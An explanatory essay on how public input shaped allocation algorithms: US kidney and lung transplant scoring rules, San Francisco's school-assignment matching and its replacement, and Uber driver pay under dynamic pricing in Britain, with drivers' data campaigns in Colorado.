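Congress made donated organs a national resource in 1984 and banned their sale, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), which describes David Robinson's research. The ban removed prices, but scarce organs still had to be matched with the people who needed them. Roth's *HHS Announces Winners of the 2026 Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes government figures that nearly 100,000 Americans are on the waiting list for a kidney and more than a dozen die each day while waiting. Hospitals performed a record 26,309 kidney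 transplants in 2022, according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2022 Annual Data Report* (2024).

When a donor dies without naming a recipient, software ranks the candidates, and hospitals accept or decline each offer on their patients' behalf. People respond to the ranking much as they would to a price. For example, patients who can afford to travel join the lists of several hospitals, because waits have been up to 20 times longer in some regions than in others.

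The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which a nonprofit called UNOS began running for the government in 1986, writes the rules through a separate committee for each organ, and the committees have chosen different values. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, point out that the liver score puts the sickest patients first, even if they may not live long after the operation, while the kidney rules reserve the best organs for people who are expected to live longest. The rules differ partly because dialysis can keep people with failed kidneys alive for years and the liver has no equivalent, but the committees must still choose how far to favour future years of life over present need.

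### From life years to a compromise

The old kidney rules could give a young donor's kidney to someone with few years to live, and an old kidney to a young patient who would later need another transplant. The first plan to fix this aimed to maximise "life years from transplant", or LYFT:

life years gained = expected years with a transplant − expected years on dialysis

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 15 more years on dialysis and 30 with a new kidney, while a 58-year-old would live 6 years on dialysis and 12 with the kidney. The first gains 15 years and the second gains 6, so the kidney goes to the younger patient, however long the older one has waited.

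In February 2007, hundreds of people, including surgeons, nurses, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors, met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss a plan for allocating donated kidneys. Robinson describes the meeting in *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), a panel discussion that shares its title with Robinson's book on the reforms. Attendees saw a chart showing that people in their 20s would get 23 percent of kidneys instead of 7 percent, and that the share going to people in their 50s would fall by about half. The plan would also have favoured people who were otherwise healthy, who were on average richer and more likely to be white.

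The lunchtime speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with a genetic disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He had run marathons and followed his doctors' advice for decades, and his kidneys had lasted into his fifties. He argued that the plan would penalize him for this by giving him a much worse chance of a transplant than if they had failed when he was young. A 25-year-old on dialysis could answer that Grawe had already lived nearly thirty years longer than she had. Both are claims about fairness, and survival data can't show which is stronger.

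The network dropped the plan, partly because of objections like Grawe's, and turned to a second one, the 20/80 proposal. The youngest fifth of kidneys would go to the youngest fifth of candidates, and the rest to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Everyone would keep roughly the same chance of a kidney, but younger people would get the kidneys that last longest. The federal government argued that this explicit use of age violated the Age Discrimination Act, which covers federally funded programmes. That objection ended the plan and led to the compromise that took effect in late 2014.

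| Plan | Rule | Likely winners | Likely losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years | Most years gained comes first | People in their 20s | People in their 50s and older |
| 20/80 | Match donors and candidates by age | Young candidates, through longer-lasting kidneys | Older candidates, who would get older kidneys |
| 2014 system | Best fifth of kidneys to the fifth of candidates with the longest expected survival; waiting time runs from the first day of dialysis | Candidates in the top fifth, and people whose doctors listed them late | Candidates outside the top fifth, and people whose doctors listed them early |

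The 2014 system still uses age, but mixes it with medical facts. For a candidate over 25 who is on dialysis and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, the survival score that Dale and colleagues reproduce comes down to:

score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

A lower score means longer expected survival. After two years of dialysis, a 35-year-old scores 0.82 and a 55-year-old scores 1.76. Diabetes raises the 35-year-old's score to 1.82, slightly worse than that of the 55-year-old without diabetes. Age therefore counts for less than it would under a strict age limit, but a young person with diabetes can lose the advantage of being young.

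The system produced by ten years of debate about age and equal chances included race in its matching score for donors. The score rated kidneys from Black donors as riskier than otherwise identical kidneys from other donors, which led hospitals to discard more of them. Researchers later found that dropping race from the formula barely affected its accuracy, which went from 0.640 to 0.639 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is a perfect prediction. The network has since removed race from the score.

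### What participation did and did not change

Robinson calls the process a relative success, though far from perfect. He had expected officials to collect opinions that people already held. In fact people influenced one another, and some changed their minds about what would be fair. They could do so because the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the system but does not run it, had made charts such as the one in Dallas, and others had written summaries in plain language. Robinson no longer thinks publishing the underlying data is enough. He also says the transplant world did little to help people with less time or money attend, whereas organisers of participatory budgeting in Brazil have paid for childcare and meals.

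The effect of the objectors in Dallas is harder to judge. The government later blocked a milder plan because of its use of age, so it might well have blocked the life-years plan too. If so, patients stopped a plan that would have failed anyway, but they stopped it earlier and for a reason that more people could accept than a point of law.

The change in how waiting time is counted probably did more for racial equality than the argument over age. Under the old rules, time counted from the day a doctor put the patient on the list. White patients were more likely to see a specialist early, so their time tended to start sooner. Since 2014, a patient who joins late gets credit back to the first day of dialysis. Robinson reports that transplant rates for listed patients of different races converged afterwards. He compares rates before and after the new rule, so other changes in those years may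 have contributed, and he covers only people who reached the list.

A later correction has stronger evidence behind it. Hospitals had used an equation for kidney function that adjusted for race, which could delay the date from which Black patients' waiting time counted. From January 2023, the network required hospitals to restore the lost time. By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had received a median of 1.7 extra years. According to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates, which makes a general rise in transplants a less likely explanation. The gain among Black candidates shrank slowly over the following months.

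Some important questions hardly came up in the ten years of debate. Fixed local zones gave patients with the same medical needs very different chances, but Robinson found that the documents scarcely mentioned geography. He thinks an algorithm's design draws attention to whatever its settings can change, which in this case included the weight on age but not the map of zones.

A lawsuit changed the geographic rules instead. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung donated just across the border in New Jersey would go first to patients there, even if they needed it less. A court acted within days, and the network replaced the lung zones with circles around each donor's hospital, later extending the approach to kidneys. Robinson concludes that "knowledge and participation don't always mean power". Holman's case also shows that a court can help someone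 whom a participatory process has overlooked, but a court has little time to study side effects. In public comments collected in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), the association of organ recovery organisations writes that wider sharing made the system fairer but caused the loss of usable kidneys. Its members are not neutral, since they bear the extra work of shipping organs further. In 2022, death rates before transplant still varied substantially between the old zones.

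The debate also left out the question of who gets onto the waiting list, and even a perfectly fair ranking would not help patients who are not on it. Hospitals may avoid listing people who seem likely to have trouble getting care after a transplant, because bad results count against the hospital. Nearly half of Americans with kidney failure whose doctors refer them for a transplant never begin the process of getting onto the list, according to NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026).

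### Asking 431 people about eight kinds of patient

The network's next project, continuous distribution, would replace the kidney system's categories with a composite score. Under the categories, a candidate just inside a boundary can rank far above one just outside it. The composite score should make small differences between patients have only small effects. The network asked for help setting the score's weights.

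*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the results of an exercise in which anyone could compare eight kinds of patient in pairs on the network's website. The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process and ran from 27 January to 23 March 2022. Staff also presented it at 11 regional meetings and ten committee meetings. Of the 431 participants, 65 percent were professionals at transplant hospitals and 11 percent were other medical or research professionals. Patients made up 10 percent, staff of organ recovery organisations 8 percent, tissue-matching laboratory staff 6 percent, and the general public and others 1 percent.

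Larkin gives the overall direction of all 28 comparisons. Counting them up produces a clear order:

| Kind of patient | Number of the other seven it beat |
|---|---|
| Medically urgent, with no way to have dialysis | 7 |
| Extremely hard to match biologically | 6 |
| Child | 4, and split with prior living donor |
| Prior living donor | 4, and split with child |
| Excellent match for longevity | 3 |
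| Has waited 10 to 15 years | 2 |
| Received a liver and now needs a kidney | 1 |
| Very near the donor's hospital | 0 |

There are no cycles of the kind that can leave a majority vote without a winner. But the order depends partly on the examples. The urgent patient will die without a transplant, which makes that comparison easy for most people, and a milder example might have ranked lower. Four days after the exercise opened, staff changed the description of the nearby patient to explain that the other candidate was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight.

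Larkin compares three versions of the weights: a raw version that counts every participant equally, one that counts the six groups equally, and the kidney committee's own. Larkin warns that the raw version leans towards the preferences of transplant hospital staff. In it, roughly 280 hospital professionals outweigh 43 patients by more than six to one. Counting the groups equally gives patients and professionals a sixth of the influence each, but it gives the same share to the "general public and other" group, which had only about four members. Each member of that group counts about as much as 65 hospital professionals. Equal group weights therefore reduce the dominance of hospital staff but give too much influence to about four people, who can't represent the American public.

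Larkin found that the weights varied between groups of participants, but on average urgency ranked first and nearness last. The working group that discussed the results in April saw broad agreement on the order, according to OPTN (2022). Changing how much each group of participants counts would therefore affect the size of the weights more than their order. The working group's draft for modelling combined the community's answers with the committee's. It gave 15 percent each to medical urgency, children and prior living donors, although participants had preferred the urgent patient to both of the others.

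Even the patients' sixth is less representative than it looks, because most of the participants in that group were transplant recipients or their relatives. People still waiting for a transplant have more to lose from a new rule, and people who never got onto the waiting list had no group of their own.

Participants' written comments included information that the paired choices could not capture. Several said that nearness should matter much more for older or damaged kidneys, which spoil sooner and are hard to place, than for good ones. They could not express that by choosing between "nearby" and "long wait" on a scale from 1 to 9. One prior donor wrote that when they gave a kidney, they were told they would go to the top of the list if they ever needed one, and that giving them a lower place would be "acting in bad faith". The weight given to prior donors is partly a promise, and breaking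 it could discourage future donors.

People at the Dallas meeting saw who would gain and lose before they argued, while those in the 2022 exercise stated their priorities first and the modelling came later. The exercise covered more of the formula, but nobody could tell from its questions what a heavier weight on longevity would do to patients in their 50s.

### From weights to targets

The committee used the exercise to choose its first weights, and the SRTR simulated the results in 2022. The committee added "donor modifiers", which change some weights according to the kidney on offer, much as the written comments had suggested. Participants had ranked nearness last, but one simulation raised its weight from 10 percent to 30 percent, as OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* (2022) shows.

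The committee then began working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who reversed the procedure. Simulation predicts the results of a given set of weights, while optimisation starts with the desired results and searches for the weights that come closest to producing them. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) note in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that policymakers' analytical tools had advanced little since computer simulation was introduced in 1995, so the new method was an improvement. But it moved the main choice of values from the weights to the list of targets, which the committee wrote.

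*Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists targets for ten attributes. For seven of them, the target is mainly to maintain something or avoid making it worse. For example, children and prior donors should keep their high priority, and people with blood types O and B should not lose access. The committee had good reasons to avoid sudden changes for people already waiting, but a method that aims to stay close to current policy will reproduce most of that policy's values, whatever weights the public suggested.

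The committee also designed the scales that convert a patient's details into points. Suppose nearness carries 10 points out of 100. On the draft scale, a candidate within 50 nautical miles of the donor's hospital gets all 10, one at 250 miles gets 8.5, and one at 500 miles gets 2.5. A steeper scale would favour nearby candidates more, even at the same weight. The committee considered one in October 2024, and Temple notes that a higher weight on nearness could have a similar effect. Having a say on the weights therefore gives people only partial control over the score.

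In September 2023 the network's board added goals to waste fewer kidneys, reduce the number that go to people out of turn, and consider a faster route for kidneys that are hard to place. These goals don't contradict the exercise, since participants chose between a near patient and a far one, and nobody asked them how many wasted kidneys they would accept for a fairer order. They might have ranked efficiency higher if the question had mentioned discarded kidneys. The new goals required further modelling, and the best of nine candidate simulations slightly underestimated how many kidneys go unused. None could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend on ice.

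### An old objection and a pause

The network invited comments on the project in early 2025. One person in its tenth region wrote that the system closely resembled LYFT, which the community had rejected years earlier. The published summary doesn't include the person's reasoning, but both plans reduce each patient to a number that includes expected survival, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of that number comes from age.

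The new score resembles the life-years plan more in form than in content. The life-years plan made extra years of life its overriding aim, while the composite score balances survival against four other goals. The committee also discussed matching kidneys to candidates by longevity across the whole range, but decided to limit this to the top fifth, according to OPTN (2025). However, the weights were not final, and later committees could raise the weight on survival without a debate like the one in Dallas. Robinson worries about this effect of scores in general, calling quantification a possible "moral anesthetic" because saying that Alice has more points than Bob hides the fact that Bob goes without.

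Other commenters wanted the network to hurry. Emma Roberts, a patient on the waiting list, begged it to move the project forward and said that the network had worked on the proposal for years while patients waited. Consultation causes delay, and much of the resulting harm falls on people who are waiting for a kidney.

From 1 July 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, paused all new work on continuous distribution. It wanted the network to deal first with out-of-sequence allocation, in which organ recovery staff skip people on the list, often to place an organ before it spoils. One committee member replied that the network could do both at once and that the new score would ease the problem. The chair pointed out that the project's goal had shifted from changing the system's format to improving the system. The kidney project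 was still on hold in November, according to OPTN (2025). HRSA's *A Year in Review* ties the pause to completion of the remedial work, and the group responsible was only moving from assessment to planning in March 2026. The weights that 431 people helped to set have not yet been used to allocate any kidneys.

### What happened with lungs

Lungs had a head start. Since 2005, software had ranked lung patients by a score built from two predictions about the next year: days of life without a transplant and days of life with one. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, give the formula:

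score = 100 × (days with − 2 × days without + 730) / 1,095

Suppose one patient would live 50 days without new lungs and 250 with them, and another would live 160 days without and 360 with. Both would gain 200 days, but the first scores 80 and the second 70 because the formula counts days without a transplant twice, which gives extra priority to urgency. That weight of 2 is a value choice, like the *w* of a delivery app.

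The 2005 score replaced a system based on waiting time. Between 2004 and 2007, the number of people on the list fell by 54 percent, deaths on the list fell by 31 percent, and the median wait dropped from almost three years to less than 141 days, according to a study that Dale and colleagues cite. The study shows that a new rule can greatly change a waiting list, but the shorter list doesn't mean that as many more people got lungs. Some of the fall probably happened because doctors had less reason to list patients early once waiting no longer earned priority.

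The composite score for lungs, which took effect in March 2023, combined urgency, survival, biology, access and location in one number. Slides from Optum Health Education (2022) show that the score also drew on a prioritisation exercise in which different groups ranked the goals differently. After two years, the network's monitoring found that short-term survival after transplant was similar before and after the change. It found no clear rise in the number of the sickest patients who died or became too ill for a transplant while waiting. Shin and colleagues add that longer follow-up is necessary.

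Patients with blood type O did worse at first. They can generally receive only type O lungs, but candidates of other types compete for those lungs because they suit almost everyone. The first weights made too little allowance for this, and analyses by a professional society showed that type O patients were at a disadvantage. The network then changed the weights. Asking participants whether "hard to match" patients deserve priority would hardly have revealed the problem, because it depends on how all the candidates on the list interact. Participants could say that blood type should not be a handicap, but finding out that the weights had made it one required data.

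Urgency raises a similar difficulty. A patient likely to live at least a year without a transplant receives less than a tenth of the urgency points, while one with only days left receives all of them. A weight on urgency therefore has most of its effect among the very sickest patients, some of whom may be too ill to benefit. Someone who votes for urgency may not expect the points to rise so steeply.

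More lungs also went to patients out of sequence after 2023. In early 2026 the board changed the lung score by emergency action. The rules required public comment within six months (OPTN, 2026), and HRSA (2026) invited comments until 3 July, after the changes had taken effect. In February, patient groups objected in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) that the board appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of its lung committee, which includes doctors and community representatives. They also said the out-of-sequence problem had largely resolved itself. Even if they were wrong about that, asking for comments after changing a rule is a weak form of consultation, because patients can only argue for undoing the change.

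A membership rule gives patients more power over the board. OPTN (2026) reports that in March 2026 the board could not conduct official business because it had too few patient and donor representatives to meet a legal minimum. The rule works a little like a veto, since it can stop every decision until the seats are filled.

### The effect of the weights and the effect of the public

The lung results from after the weights changed don't isolate the effect of the new weights, because hospitals' practices and methods of preserving lungs were changing too. They also can't show what public input contributed, because nobody knows which weights the committee would have chosen alone. A given formula ranks patients in the same order no matter who chose it, so who chose it would matter only if that changed people's behaviour, for example by making them more willing to donate or making staff less willing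 to skip the list.

The life-years plan comes closer to a test of the objectors' influence, because the SRTR had forecast its effects. The share of all kidneys going to people in their 20s would have risen by 16 percentage points. The 2014 system left each age group's chances of receiving a kidney about the same. If the objectors alone stopped the plan, they therefore kept about one kidney in six from moving to people in their 20s, but if the government would have stopped it anyway, they may not have changed any transplants.

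The network already had the tools to separate the two effects for the composite score. It had three sets of weights, one from all the participants, one that counted each group equally and one from the committee, and a program that predicts who receives each kidney. Running each set through the program with the same donors and scales would show how many transplants depended on whose answers the network used. The draft for modelling instead combined the community's answers with the committee's. This may be a sensible way to reach a compromise, but it makes it impossible to see how much the public's answers affected the result.

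## Deployed systems: school places and ride-hailing pay

Kidney patients could study a proposed formula and object before it took effect. Parents in San Francisco and Uber drivers in Britain had much less say over the rules for school places and pay. Both groups gained some influence later, parents through an elected school board and drivers by collecting records of their own trips.

### How deferred acceptance fills schools

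Many cities let families rank schools and use a matching algorithm to assign the places. The district sets the rules that determine each school's priority order for pupils. Younger siblings or children who live nearby might come first, with a lottery to break ties. One common method is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962.

Suppose three schools have one place each, and the third, Lake, takes anyone:

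| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's choices | Park | Hill | Lake |
| Leo's choices | Hill | Park | Lake |
| Nina's choices | Hill | Park | Lake |
| Hill's priorities | Maya | Nina | Leo |
| Park's priorities | Leo | Maya | Nina |

The algorithm goes through five rounds:

1. All three pupils apply to their first choice. Park holds its place for Maya. Hill holds its place for Nina, who has priority over Leo there, and rejects Leo.
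2. Leo applies to Park. He has priority over Maya, so Park takes him and rejects her.
3. Maya applies to Hill, which takes her and rejects Nina.
4. Nina applies to Park, which keeps Leo.
5. Nina applies to Lake, which has room. Everyone now has a school, so the places become final.

Families can't gain by misreporting their preferences, a property that economists call strategy-proofness. Leo lost nothing at Park by trying Hill first, because Park was holding its place for Maya only provisionally. If first-round offers were final, Leo would end up at Lake, so he would do better to pretend that Park was his favourite.

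The result also leaves no justified envy, which means no pupil would prefer a place that went to someone with lower priority for it. Nina would rather be at Hill or Park, but Maya and Leo have priority over her there.

The drawback is that Maya and Leo would both like to swap places. Another method, top trading cycles, lets them do so. Each pupil points to a favourite school, and each school points to the pupil with the highest priority. Maya points to Park, Park to Leo, Leo to Hill, and Hill back to Maya, so Maya gets Park and Leo gets Hill. This method is strategy-proof too, but it leaves Nina with justified envy, because Leo has the place at Hill and she had priority over him. She has little to complain about if her priority came from a lottery number, but if the district gave it to her because her local school was failing, the swap undoes the help the district meant to give her.

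### Why San Francisco adopted an algorithm and then dropped it

San Francisco's neighbourhoods are heavily segregated, so sending children to the nearest school tends to produce segregated schools. A court order imposed strict racial quotas in 1983, but a lawsuit in 1999 forced the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) to stop assigning pupils by race, according to World Journal's *聯合學區抽籤入學改革停滯 舊金山家長沮喪*. The district then tried assigning them using an index of income, home language and mothers' education.

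In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) began using a variant of top trading cycles to assign school places. The district's official goals were to reverse racial isolation, give all children fair access to good programmes, and make the process transparent. Families could rank any of the city's elementary schools. Siblings of current pupils had top priority, followed by children from the areas where schools had the lowest test scores. By 2018 segregation had increased, and many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. That December, the board voted unanimously to develop a new system (SFUSD 2018).

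To find the reasons, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi interviewed 13 parents, read 12 Reddit discussions, and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017 (*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, 2021).

None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Many believed that "the lottery", as they called it, was mostly or entirely random, although chance only broke ties between children with equal priority. One parent had heard from some people that she should list as many schools as possible, and from others that listing only two would improve her chances at both. The second tip is wrong for a strategy-proof algorithm, because a longer list can't reduce a child's chance at the schools on top, and a short one risks the child being assigned to a school the family never considered. The guarantee that parents can safely rank schools in their true order of preference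 is of little use to those who haven't heard of it or don't believe it.

Forming an honest ranking also takes time. The city had 72 elementary programmes, and one parent compared touring them to a full-time job. Children from the low-scoring areas listed 5.5 schools on average, other children 11.6, and white children 16.5. Robertson and colleagues suggest that longer lists may reflect strategic behaviour. Longer lists could equally reflect more time for research, or greater worry about missing out, since only 58 percent of children without area priority got their first choice, compared with 96 percent of those with it.

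By that measure, the priority worked very well. But children with priority enrolled in schools where an average of 45.0 percent of third graders met the state's English standards, compared with 57.2 percent for other children. The average for schools in their own neighbourhoods was 31.6 percent, so they closed about half of the gap with other children. Part of the remaining gap may be explained by families who couldn't get to a popular school or expected their child to be treated badly there. One parent without a car said a counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council also warned that Black children faced racism in racially diverse classrooms.

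The interviews are better evidence of confusion than of these constraints. All 12 parents who gave their backgrounds came from households with at least one university degree, only one reported a low income, and none was Black. If these parents could not follow the system, others probably struggled too, but researchers would need to ask poorer families why they chose as they did.

### Choosing among the schools that exist

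A parent could use the application form to rank Hill above Lake, but not to ask for a counsellor at Lake. Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that this makes rankings an unequal form of participation, because they are most useful to families who already like some of the available schools and can reach them. The advisory council wanted strong programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, with protected access for local children, which families could not request by ranking existing schools.

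The economist Parag Pathak has argued that rankings carry some of this information anyway, because a district can use them to see which schools need help and which it might close. Competition for pupils should also push unpopular schools to improve. Robertson and colleagues found that parents often relied on other parents' opinions and on test scores, both of which reflect who attends a school as well as how good it is. A school can therefore lose pupils, and the money that comes with them, without teaching badly. A district can use low demand to decide which schools to look into, but someone still has to ask families what is wrong.

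Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weight features such as distance or language programmes, comment on the order of priorities, and discuss the system's goals together. Weights would save parents some research, but the district would choose the features, and wealthier families might put most of their weight on test scores. Letting families comment on the order of priorities would give them more power. Those near popular schools would have good reason to ask that local children come first, so the district would again have to decide how to count groups of different sizes.

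### Whether the algorithm caused the segregation

The economist Zoë Hitzig objects to the algorithm's underlying goal. As Robertson and Salehi summarise her argument, matching algorithms are designed around the ideal that every child gets their first choice, and fall short of it only because popular schools are full. This ideal assumes a view of justice, based on equality of opportunity, that a community may not share, yet economists often present the result as simply optimal. Hitzig calls the mismatch between the model's values and the community's a normative gap.

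Suppose two schools have 50 places each, and 50 white families put one school first while 50 Black families put the other first. Either algorithm gives every child their first choice, so nobody is envious, but the schools are completely segregated. A district that cares about integration would consider this a complete failure, even though it is a perfect result for a district that cares only about choice.

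The example also supports a market designer's answer to Hitzig, that the segregation came from families' choices rather than the algorithm. On this view, another matching method would have produced much the same result. Robertson and Salehi themselves cite the board's finding that San Francisco's schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. Economists have also developed matching methods with diversity targets, which a district can choose to adopt where the law allows.

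This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does not answer Hitzig's objection. The district's first goal was to reverse racial isolation, and it adopted a method that serves a different goal. In March 2026, 69 percent of families in the main round, across all grades, got their first choice, according to KTVU's *SFUSD families learn school assignments in annual lottery*. Seven months later the board voted to drop the system for elementary schools.

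The defence also assumes that families' choices would have been the same under another policy. Rachel Norton, a board member, worried that citywide choice sent the message that schools in some neighbourhoods were not good, according to SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students*. San Francisco Public Press' *school board stalls on effort to address racial isolation* reports that she had earlier given little weight to a simulation by Matt Kasman, a doctoral student at Stanford, because it relied on choices that parents had made under the existing rules. Kasman had found that a proposal to reduce the preference for children from areas with low-scoring schools would slightly increase racial isolation.

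The district's records don't establish why segregation rose after 2011, since housing costs, private schools and changes in the city's population could all have contributed. The finding that many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods is stronger evidence, because a neighbourhood roughly shows who would attend a school with a local intake. The comparison is imperfect, since some families would have moved or chosen private schools if they had to use the local school. The finding is also evidence against citywide choice as a policy, whichever algorithm assigns the places.

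### A plan that parents liked less

The goals of the 2018 resolution were predictability, transparency, access to neighbourhood schools, equity and integration. After community workshops and simulations by Stanford researchers, the board adopted a plan in December 2020, according to SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy*. Families would rank schools within a zone, and a formula would combine their rankings with diversity categories such as household income and academic performance, as KALW (2020) reported. The district first planned to start with the kindergarten class of 2023, then delayed the start to the class of 2026. In April 2025 it postponed the plan again, citing "district circumstances" in its *April 2025 Update* (2025).

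On 13 October 2026 the board chose a different approach. Every family would have a guaranteed place at a school near home and could apply elsewhere only for citywide programmes, such as language classes or schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the vote was 5–2 and that parents supported the plan less than an alternative with more choice. The district's survey of families closed four days before the vote. *As SFUSD grapples with lottery system, parents say they want better schools* (KALW, 2026) reports that nearly 3,000 families had replied by the week before the vote.

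The guarantee helps some families much more than others. Families near popular schools raised few objections, according to World Journal's *金山聯合學區取消抽籤入學*. But in 2017, about three-quarters of the children with area priority enrolled outside the low-scoring areas, and the new plan will make that harder. In KALW's *The end of the San Francisco enrollment lottery* (2026), Adlah Chisti, a parent and former teacher who takes two buses to get her child to school, said that many schools in the city's southeast have no counsellor or social worker on site. Matt Alexander, a board member, argued that the plan would lead the district to invest in such schools, but Chisti doubted it.

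Her doubt is reasonable, because the board has committed to the guarantee before settling how much money each school will get. The boundaries, the places for special programmes and the treatment of siblings are also undecided. These decisions will determine whether the plan increases or reduces segregation, since a boundary can separate two segregated neighbourhoods or join them. SFUSD (2026) promises meetings with families in many languages before the final vote on 13 April 2027. The new system would start in the 2028–29 school year.

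### Uber separates the fare from the driver's pay

Uber's drivers in Britain had no elected board to change their rules. For years the company based fares on distance and time and took a fixed share, first 20 percent and later 25. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the country by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, taking into account the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it does not disclose.

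Under the fixed share, drivers automatically earned more whenever Uber charged passengers more. Dynamic pricing ended that link. Drivers also stopped seeing what passengers paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, recovered much of the missing information. People in Britain have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit, 258 drivers used this right and shared records of more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Drivers also helped decide what to measure and how to count working time.

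| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only trips and drives to pick-ups | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour of a driver's trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Hourly pay fell by 14 percent if waiting counts as work and by 3 percent if it does not, so most of the loss came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that time spent logged in and available is working time, but Uber still pays only from when a driver accepts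 a trip.

The averages hide large differences between drivers. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Newer drivers had higher rates, which raised the overall average.

### How a stable share can bring in more money

Before the study appeared, media reports put Uber's cut at up to 47 percent on some trips. A spokesman responded that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for many years. The average in the drivers' records supports this, but a stable average share can still bring Uber more money.

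Binns and colleagues found in the records that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips and sometimes lost money on cheap ones. Uber's share of total fares can therefore be higher than its average share per trip. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and Uber keeps £1, or 10 percent, while another pays £40 and Uber keeps £16, or 40 percent. The average of the two shares is 25 percent, but Uber has kept £17 of the £50, or 34 percent. A fixed 25 percent would have brought in £12.50.

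Their estimate that Uber now keeps 38 percent more per hour probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's share was still 20 percent for the first year of that period. Some of the rise may also be inflation, if the two amounts aren't adjusted for it. The year just before dynamic pricing would have been the best comparison, but a change in Uber's records left no usable data on its share for that year.

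Uber began to show drivers its average weekly share in December 2024. It subtracts passenger discounts and costs such as road charges before calculating this figure, while Binns and colleagues do not subtract them. There are arguments for both methods, but drivers can't work out from a weekly average which trips pay them badly.

### Whether pay became harder to predict

Experienced drivers plan their shifts around what trips usually pay. To test whether past trips were still a useful guide to pay, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year from more than 60 facts about each trip. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, 0 means they were no better than guessing the average pay every time, and a negative score means they were worse than that.

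A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 on 2022 data, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 on 2023 data. A model trained on 2023 data then scored 0.89 on 2024 data. This suggests that pay had changed to a new pattern, which drivers could eventually learn.

The break may be smaller than −54 implies. Binns and colleagues write that data from before 2022 consistently failed to predict the later years, yet in their results a model trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 for 2024. Uber also changed the meaning of a fare field in its records in February 2022. If the models used that field, a change in bookkeeping could look like a change in pay. These scores are therefore weak evidence for the drivers' complaints about unpredictable pay, though the complaints may well be justified.

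The records are better evidence that conditions worsened than that dynamic pricing was the cause. Uber's share clearly varies from trip to trip because the new rule allows it to, but the longer waits could have another explanation. Drivers complained of a recruitment drive, and more drivers competing for the same passengers would wait longer under any pricing rule. Binns and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of pricing and recruitment. Their 258 volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the country, may also have had more trouble with the company than most.

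A firmer answer would require Uber to introduce a pricing rule in randomly chosen cities before the rest and release the results. Uber has the records to make such comparisons, but drivers can't require it to make them or publish what it finds.

### FairFare and the Colorado law

In Colorado, drivers used similar data to change the law. A union there had backed a 2023 transparency bill that failed. Some of its organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal figures. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe in *FairFare* the tool they built with the union to give it figures of its own.

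The researchers first planned to put a code in each car that passengers could scan to report their fare. Drivers pointed out that if a passenger complained, Uber might close the driver's account. The team switched to a payroll-data service that, with a driver's permission, collects fares and pay from the driver's Uber account.

Forty-five drivers contributed 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber's average share of fares was 30 percent, which is probably a little high because the researchers excluded rides on which the company lost money. The share peaked at around 44 percent in 2021–2022 and fell to about 24 percent in 2024. Drivers who answered a survey guessed that Uber took 55 percent of their fares and thought 21 percent would be fair. The true figure for them was 33 percent, lower than they guessed but higher than they thought fair.

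Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-75 in June 2024. Since February 2025, the law has required ride-hailing companies to show on one screen, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips. It also gives drivers more information about each offer, more time to decide, and a clearer process when a company closes their account. The law does not set minimum pay or limit the company's share.

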